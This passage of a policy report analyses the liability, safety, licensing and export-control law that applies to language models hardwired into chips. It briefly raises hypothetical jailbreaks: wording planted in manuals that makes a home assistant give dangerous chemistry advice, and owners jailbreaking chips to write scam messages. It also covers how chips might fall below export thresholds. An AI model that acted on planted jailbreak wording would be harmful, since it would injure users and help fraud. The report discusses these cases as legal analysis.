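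A request to the developer would achieve more if the developer hardwired its own closed model and sold the chips itself, because it could stop sales immediately. Chips already sold would keep working unless they had an off-switch.

If that closed model posed systemic risk, its provider would also have to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft. That infrastructure arguably includes the chips in customers' possession. The European Commission considers the theft of a model's weights a serious incident that the provider must report, and this would presumably include someone photographing the weights in a chip's metal. The developer also couldn't avoid the systemic-risk rules by pointing to a signature check or an off-switch, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from them.

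National authorities have more influence over the assistant, because the device maker is its provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* summary, authorities can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the Act's rules. But few of those rules apply to a low-risk assistant, so it might be dangerous without breaking any of them.

The Act defines recall as returning a system, taking it out of service or disabling it, but only for systems made available to "deployers". That term excludes people who use AI for personal purposes, so, read literally, the definition doesn't cover an assistant in someone's kitchen.

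The AI Act leaves product safety law in force, and that law fills much of this gap. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, authorities can order the recall of a dangerous consumer product. The company must normally offer the owner a choice of at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and refund. If no filter or adapter can make the assistant safe, the remaining options are a new device or a refund.

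The Commission might therefore deal with a flaw in the model while a national authority deals with the same flaw in the assistant. If Meta sold an assistant containing its own model, the Commission's AI Office would have sole responsibility for that system under the AI Act, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

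The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The assistant works offline but accepts a USB stick, so it's almost certainly covered. The chip maker has duties too, because it sells the chip separately as a component. The law excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, so it wouldn't cover a hearing aid that the EU regulates as one.

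For products placed on the market from 11 December 2027, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The period is normally at least five years, but can be shorter if the product will probably be used for less time. Where applicable, the design must allow security updates to fix vulnerabilities. Companies that break these requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

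The cut-off date applies to each unit, not each product line. An assistant that the device maker supplied to a shop in March 2027 falls outside most of these requirements unless someone later substantially changes it. An identical one supplied in January 2028 must meet all of them. A device maker that expects to keep selling the assistant after the cut-off date should design it for the later rules from the start.

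The law doesn't ban parts that nobody can rewrite. A device maker could probably comply by updating the assistant's filter or sending out an adapter, if that removed the vulnerability. Otherwise, it would need another remedy, possibly a recall. A hardwired chip is therefore easiest to defend legally when the software around it can still change. A product with no update route carries the most legal risk, because its manufacturer would be relying on the regulator to accept that the update requirement didn't apply.

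Legal responsibility depends largely on whether a model's harmful behaviour is a vulnerability, which the law defines as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. The assistant's flaw seems to qualify, because an attacker could put the wording that triggers it in a manual and post it online. If the assistant got its chemistry wrong without any such wording, the mistake could be just as dangerous but not count as a vulnerability.

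A jailbreak is harder to classify if the owner uses it to write scam messages, and the Act's text doesn't settle the question. The EU's definition of a cyber threat includes events that could harm people other than the system's users, which might cover the scam's victims. But the Act is mainly meant to protect products from attackers, and here the attacker is the product's owner.

The reporting rules are clearer. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability, including in products already on sale. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Exploitation counts only if a malicious actor does it without the system owner's permission, so manufacturers don't have to report an owner jailbreaking their own chip. But if they have reliable evidence that someone has planted the jailbreak wording in other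 people's manuals, they must report it.

### Who pays for the injury

The owner who damaged her lungs can rely on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, because her assistant went on sale after 9 December 2026. EU countries must write the Directive into their own law by that date. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product, and a chip is one anyway because it is a physical object. HC1 cards sold on or before 9 December remain under the older rules.

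She could claim from the device maker, and from the chip maker if its component made the assistant defective. If both are liable, she can recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost. A claim against Meta would be harder because the Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Llama is free, but its licence has restrictions and Meta is a business, so a court would have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

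A manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. This defense isn't available if the defect comes from the lack of a safety update that was within the manufacturer's control, and being able to supply the update counts as control. The Directive doesn't require updates, but a device maker that could have sent out a filter and didn't may be liable for the resulting harm.

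A manufacturer wouldn't escape liability by making the assistant impossible to update. The flaw was already in the weights when the chip left the factory, so neither company could claim that it appeared later.

Their best argument would probably be that nobody could have discovered the flaw at the time. The Directive allows this defence, though individual countries can exclude it. The test is whether the most advanced knowledge available could have revealed the flaw, regardless of what the company knew. The argument looks weak here because researchers have been able to study Llama 3.1 8B since July 2024, and the device maker could have tried unusual manuals on the assistant before selling it. It would be stronger if the attack relied on a technique invented after the sale.

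Manufacturers of fixed chips might have a small legal advantage. A manufacturer that can still update a product keeps control of it and has to keep up with new research, whereas one that can't is arguably expected to discover flaws only up to the time of sale. No court has considered this argument for an AI model, and a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on it, since the Cyber Resilience Act favours products that can be updated. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm someone suffered.

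Hardwiring may also make a defect easier to prove. A hosted model can change between an injury and a trial, but an expert for the injured owner could put the same question to the same hardwired chip years later. To repeat the answer exactly, the expert would also need the original adapter, software and settings, so the device maker should keep copies of every version of them.

The Directive covers injury, damage to property and some loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. Someone who lost money to a scam message written by a model hardwired into a chip couldn't use the Directive to claim from the chip maker.

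### Frontier-model laws in American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold.

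Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 1/140 of the computing needed to reach the threshold. A developer would have to train a model of the same size on roughly 2,100 trillion tokens to cross it. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 also fall below the threshold by the same kind of estimate. In California, a chip maker that only compresses someone else's model is also unlikely to count as its developer, because the definition depends on who trained the model.

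Small models aren't automatically exempt everywhere, however. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models trained to imitate a frontier model, so the maker of a small model trained this way should check the final, amended law. It should also check which models and developers Illinois's SB 315 covers and when the bill's duties begin.

A frontier developer that hardwired its own largest model into a chip would still have duties under California's frontier AI law. But that law is mainly about disclosure and reporting, and it contains no procedure for recalling chips.

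An American owner injured by the assistant would more likely sue under state law on defective products or negligence. American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that treated a chatbot app as a product. The owner of a hardwired assistant would have an easier argument, because the faulty model is part of a physical object she bought.

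### Whether the model's licence binds a later buyer

The chip maker needs Meta's permission to copy Llama into its chips. The Llama 3.1 licence gives that permission but requires anyone who distributes a product containing the model to include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Licensees must also follow an acceptable-use policy that prohibits fraud, weapons development and other harmful uses.

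That policy requires licensees to tell users about known dangers of their AI systems. Once the researcher has published the flaw, a device maker that doesn't warn users could breach the licence as well as safety law. The licence also requires licensees to cover Meta's costs if someone sues Meta over a licensee's use or distribution of the model. If the injured owner won a claim against Meta, Meta could try to recover the money from the chip maker.

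These terms probably don't bind someone who buys the assistant second-hand. A contract normally binds only people who agree to it. The licence treats using the model as acceptance, but a court might disagree if the buyer never saw the terms. The device maker could include the policy in its own sales contract, but that contract probably wouldn't bind a second-hand buyer either.

Copyright may give Meta less control over the buyer of a chip than over someone who downloads the weights. Running a downloaded model copies the weights into the computer's memory, which may require the copyright holder's permission if copyright protects weights at all. A hardwired chip uses the weights where they are, so running it makes no new copy. In the EU and the United States, people can generally resell a physical copy first sold with the copyright holder's permission. Whether these rules apply to a model in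 a chip is untested.

If the chip maker breaches the licence, Meta can terminate the licence and require the company to delete the model and stop using it. The company can delete its files and stop making chips, but it can only delete the model from unsold chips by destroying them.

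## Export controls and limits on computing power

A company that wants to sell hardwired chips abroad also has to comply with export law. The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips, and its rules cover many chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's, make with American technology. Whether a chip is restricted depends mainly on how many calculations it can do per second. This measure works fairly well for GPUs but much less well for chips that can run only one model.

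### Why governments regulate chips and computing power

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, often called compute. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, a compute policy researcher, explains that data and algorithms are hard to control because people can easily copy them. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, they come from a small number of suppliers, and several people can't each use a chip's full capacity at once. At the time, Heim thought probably fewer than 30 organisations worldwide were using more than 1,000 AI chips for months at a time. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules about them affect few other products.

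Governments regulate compute in two ways. Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's frontier-model law use the number of calculations that went into training a model as a rough guide to how capable it is. Export controls limit which countries can buy the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) justifies the controls on the grounds that advanced AI could help China design weapons and plan military operations. In October 2023 the bureau extended the controls to some weaker chips after learning that they were nearly as good for training.

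### Which assumptions a one-model chip breaks

The controls are based on the assumption that a chip that can run AI can also train it. That is true of a GPU, but even 10,000 HC1s couldn't train a small model, because training means changing the weights over and over, and the HC1's weights are hardwired. The chips could generate text for training another model, but text from such a weak model would be of limited use.

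The controls are also based on the assumption that fast AI needs fast memory. In December 2024 the bureau restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed weights to a data-centre GPU. The HC1 doesn't use any high-bandwidth memory, so a country that can't buy it could still use hardwired chips.

A hardwired chip also doesn't need the newest manufacturing process. TSMC makes the HC1 with a 6-nanometre process, several years older than its most advanced one, and Li's design assumes an even older 28-nanometre process.

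Training thresholds have a different weakness, which is that the number of calculations used to train a model stays the same whether it runs on one chip or ten million. A country with few GPUs can't now run a large model for its whole population, even if it has the weights. Cheap hardwired chips would loosen that limit without anyone training a new model.

### The US performance test

The export rules give each chip a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

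TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A model like Llama does roughly one for each weight every time it processes a token, so the HC1's claimed speed implies:

8 billion weights × 17,000 tokens per second ≈ 136 trillion operations per second

The chip multiplies two numbers, and the bit length is that of the longer one. One number is a weight, which has three or six bits on the HC1. The other is an intermediate result, whose length Taalas has not disclosed. The score is about 1,090 if the bit length is 4 and about 2,180 if it is 8. The lower score is probably too low, because some weights have six bits.

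The main threshold is a score of 4,800. To cover smaller chips that buyers could combine, the rules also use performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (815 for the HC1). A data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 is in the main category if its density is at least 5.92. A lower category covers chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

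| Bit length | Score at 17,000 tokens per second | Performance density | Category | Speed needed to score 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,088 | 1.3 | None | 75,000 tokens per second |
| 8 | 2,176 | 2.7 | None | 37,500 tokens per second |
| 16 | 4,352 | 5.3 | Lower category | 18,750 tokens per second |

At 8 bits, the chip would be outside the controls but within about 10% of the threshold for the lower category. The next generation could exceed the main threshold, since a chip with 20 billion weights and the same speed would score 5,440 at 8 bits.

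### Why the result is uncertain

The rule counts the highest theoretical rate, but 17,000 tokens per second is the speed for one user. If each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers has its own circuits on the chip, several layers might work at once on different users' tokens. At 8 bits, the score would pass 4,800 if three layers could work at once. If all 32 could, it would be nearly 70,000, more than four times that of an Nvidia H100. Shared circuits or heat may prevent this, but Taalas has not published enough about the design for an outsider to tell.

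It's also unclear what counts as a multiplication. If engineers have guessed correctly how the HC1 works, the chip multiplies each input by only 16 possible values and then selects the right product for each weight. Counting only the physical multipliers would give a very low score. The bureau would more likely count the calculation the chip effectively performs, because the rule covers application-specific chips and processors that calculate inside memory.

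In practice, the rule uses the highest processing rate that the manufacturer gives in its manual or brochure. Taalas advertises tokens per second, which doesn't establish that rate. AMD should therefore calculate the peak rate from the circuit design and ask the bureau for an official classification before exporting the chip.

A chip that scores below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Taalas can't easily claim this exemption for the HC1, because it designed the chip for servers, but the maker of a similar chip for a home assistant could.

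### What a controlled chip would need

If the HC1 falls under the controls, AMD will generally need a licence or an exception to send it to China and many other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but excluded qualifying American companies there.

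The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case decisions on exports to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of external memory bandwidth. Chips outside this policy face a presumption of denial. The HC1 has no external memory, so it would pass the bandwidth test. But the policy's summary limits it to chips already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it on 15 January 2026, and Taalas announced the HC1 a month later. The policy also applies only to exports from the United States, so AMD couldn't use it to ship chips directly from Taiwan.

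The November rule also covers remote access. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence for covered chips if a data centre will use them to give companies from arms-embargoed countries, including China, access to a combined score above 12 million. That is about 750 H100s. At 8 bits and 17,000 tokens per second, about 5,500 HC1s would reach the same total, and they would produce almost 40 times as much text as the H100s would at the rate Verma measured for the same model. If the HC1's score is too low for it to be a covered chip, a data centre in Malaysia could apparently rent out any number of them to Chinese companies without this licence.

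### The presumption for chips with many transistors

A chip factory can't easily check a customer's claims about a chip's performance, and the bureau has found buyers using intermediaries and shell companies to get around the controls. So since January 2025, factories have had to presume that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or newer process is a controlled data-centre chip.

Under the 2025 text, a factory or approved packaging company can overcome the presumption by confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The HC1, with 53 billion, exceeds all of these limits.

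The other way to overcome the presumption depends on who designed the chip. AMD is on the bureau's list of approved designers, so TSMC shouldn't have to treat AMD's hardwired chips as controlled just because of their size, though AMD still has to calculate their score. Taalas was not on the original list, but as a Canadian company it could have become an "authorised" designer by agreeing to give TSMC information to pass to the bureau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extends this option until 31 December 2026. After that, a designer has to apply for approval and remains authorised for only 180 days after applying.

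Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrowed the options for designers with neither status. The change affects new companies more than AMD. A start-up with a chip as large as the HC1 already needed one of the two statuses, because the chip had too many transistors to qualify under the limits. Chinese designers can't get either status, so TSMC would need a licence to supply them with a chip that large. At the HC1's 6.6 transistors per weight, a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors could hold up to about 4.5 billion weights.

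### Exporting a model inside a chip

In January 2025, the United States introduced the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule, which included a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies from the United States and certain allies could export controlled weights without a licence, except to arms-embargoed countries.

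The requirement never had any practical effect. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) records that the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, and that officials were told not to enforce it. But the text stayed in the regulations, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) noted more than a year later. The law firm Pillsbury warned that exporters still faced some legal risk, because the government has five years to bring a case. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the requirement.

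The United States no longer has a specific control on exporting model weights. If a developer hardwired its best closed model into a chip, the export test would measure the chip's performance but not the model's capability. Each chip is scored separately, so spreading a model over 50 chips wouldn't raise the score. If every chip scored below the limits, the developer could probably sell the set in most countries without a licence. Other export rules would still apply, including those against supplying blacklisted companies or weapons programmes.

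The AI Diffusion Rule would have affected such a product both when the developer sent its weights to TSMC in Taiwan and when it sold the finished chips abroad. Sending the weights is itself an export, though an American company could probably have used the exception for this. It isn't clear whether the rule would have treated a finished chip as a copy of the weights inside it. A future rule should explicitly treat it as one, because a rival government could easily afford to recover the weights from the metal layers and could then retrain the model on GPUs.

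People in most countries can already download Llama 3.1 8B, so restricting exports of the HC1 could only deny them the chip's speed and low running cost.

### The case for one-model chips as a safer export

*AI baked into silicon* suggests selling a country a million chips with a model adapted to its language and culture. The country could use them for public administration and health care without depending on a foreign supplier every day, and the seller would not hand over general computing power. The chips would age, so the buyer wouldn't gain a lasting advantage.

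Exporting hardwired chips would fit American policy. Miller & Chevalier describe a July 2025 government plan to export complete packages of AI hardware, models and software to allies. A hardwired chip would also leave the exporter with less to monitor than a GPU would. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, against Nvidia's terms, which nobody could do with HC1s. They also argue that governments might need fewer export restrictions if they could be confident about how buyers use their chips. The seller of a hardwired chip knows which base model it runs without putting a tracking device in the chip.

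The essay adds that the chips couldn't run other models, such as ones built for military purposes. The chips could still be put to military use, because a general language model can summarise intelligence reports or write propaganda. An adapter could also tune the model to military vocabulary. The argument is strongest for a modest model on a chip that accepts only signed adapters.

The effect of exporting a hardwired chip also depends on what the exporter would otherwise sell. A hardwired chip gives the buyer much less than a GPU does, but more than an account with a hosted service. Heim points out that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government has far less control over hardware once it has left the country.

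### The case against

A country that moved everyday AI work onto hardwired chips could use its GPUs for training instead. *AI baked into silicon* raises this possibility for China. By Verma's measurements, one HC1 could replace about five H100s serving Llama 3.1 8B to many users. At that rate, 10,000 HC1s could free roughly 50,000 GPUs, but only if the country had that many running such a small model. Mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek R1 would benefit less.

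According to the essay, the gain would probably not be large because the models on the chips would soon be out of date, and a country with limited factory capacity should make flexible chips instead. This seems right for frontier research but less convincing for routine work such as translation or sorting documents, where an old model may be good enough for years. The hardwired HC1 has almost the same area as the H100, so for one small model it does about five times as much work with the same amount of silicon.

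Hardwired chips would also weaken export controls on high-bandwidth memory. Governments restrict this memory to limit how much AI a rival can run as well as how much it can train, but the HC1 runs a model without it. Controlling exports of the finished chips would partly restore the limit on running AI, unless the rival can make its own chips.

The last objection is that the exporter can't recall the chips if a buyer resells them to a hostile group, or if researchers discover that the model is better at cyber attacks than anyone thought. This objection is strongest for closed models, since nobody can recall an open-weight model anyway. A government that wanted the benefits of selling hardwired chips abroad could permit exports of models that are already open and require a licence for closed ones above a certain capability. It would have to test the model, because the chip's score is almost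 no guide to what the model can do.

### Whether Chinese factories could make them

*AI baked into silicon* calls Chinese production "not unthinkable", because Taalas uses a process that is a few generations old. The best public evidence is the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. The analysis company TechInsights took the phone apart in 2023 and found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. That is close to the HC1's 6 nanometres, and SMIC did it without the extreme ultraviolet machines that export controls keep out of China.

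A phone processor is much smaller than an HC1, however. Huawei's measured about 107 square millimetres, and large chips are harder to make because each is more likely to contain a defect. A simple estimate is:

share of chips without defects ≈ e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

If a factory averaged 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 81% of the phone processors would be free of defects, but only 20% of chips the size of the HC1 would be. SMIC's real defect rate is not public. A GPU maker can switch off a faulty section and still sell the chip. That is harder when every section holds part of the model, though a few wrong weights might do little harm.

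Sales of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which are larger than phone processors, don't show how many large chips SMIC can produce. TechInsights found that TSMC had made the processors in some Ascend chips.

The HC1's design wouldn't transfer directly to a 7-nanometre process. The chip uses TSMC's 6-nanometre process, which fits about 18% more logic into a given area than its 7-nanometre one, and it is already close to the maximum size for a single chip. A 7-nanometre version would probably have to hold fewer weights or use two chips. Chinese factories also make 28-nanometre chips in large numbers, and these could hold small models for household devices. The American presumption about advanced chips doesn't apply to a process that old.

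China can probably make small hardwired chips now, and could make some as large as the HC1 at a higher cost. No Chinese company appears to have announced one. China would also need a design that packs in the weights as tightly as Taalas does, but export controls on finished chips would do little to stop Chinese engineers from developing one.
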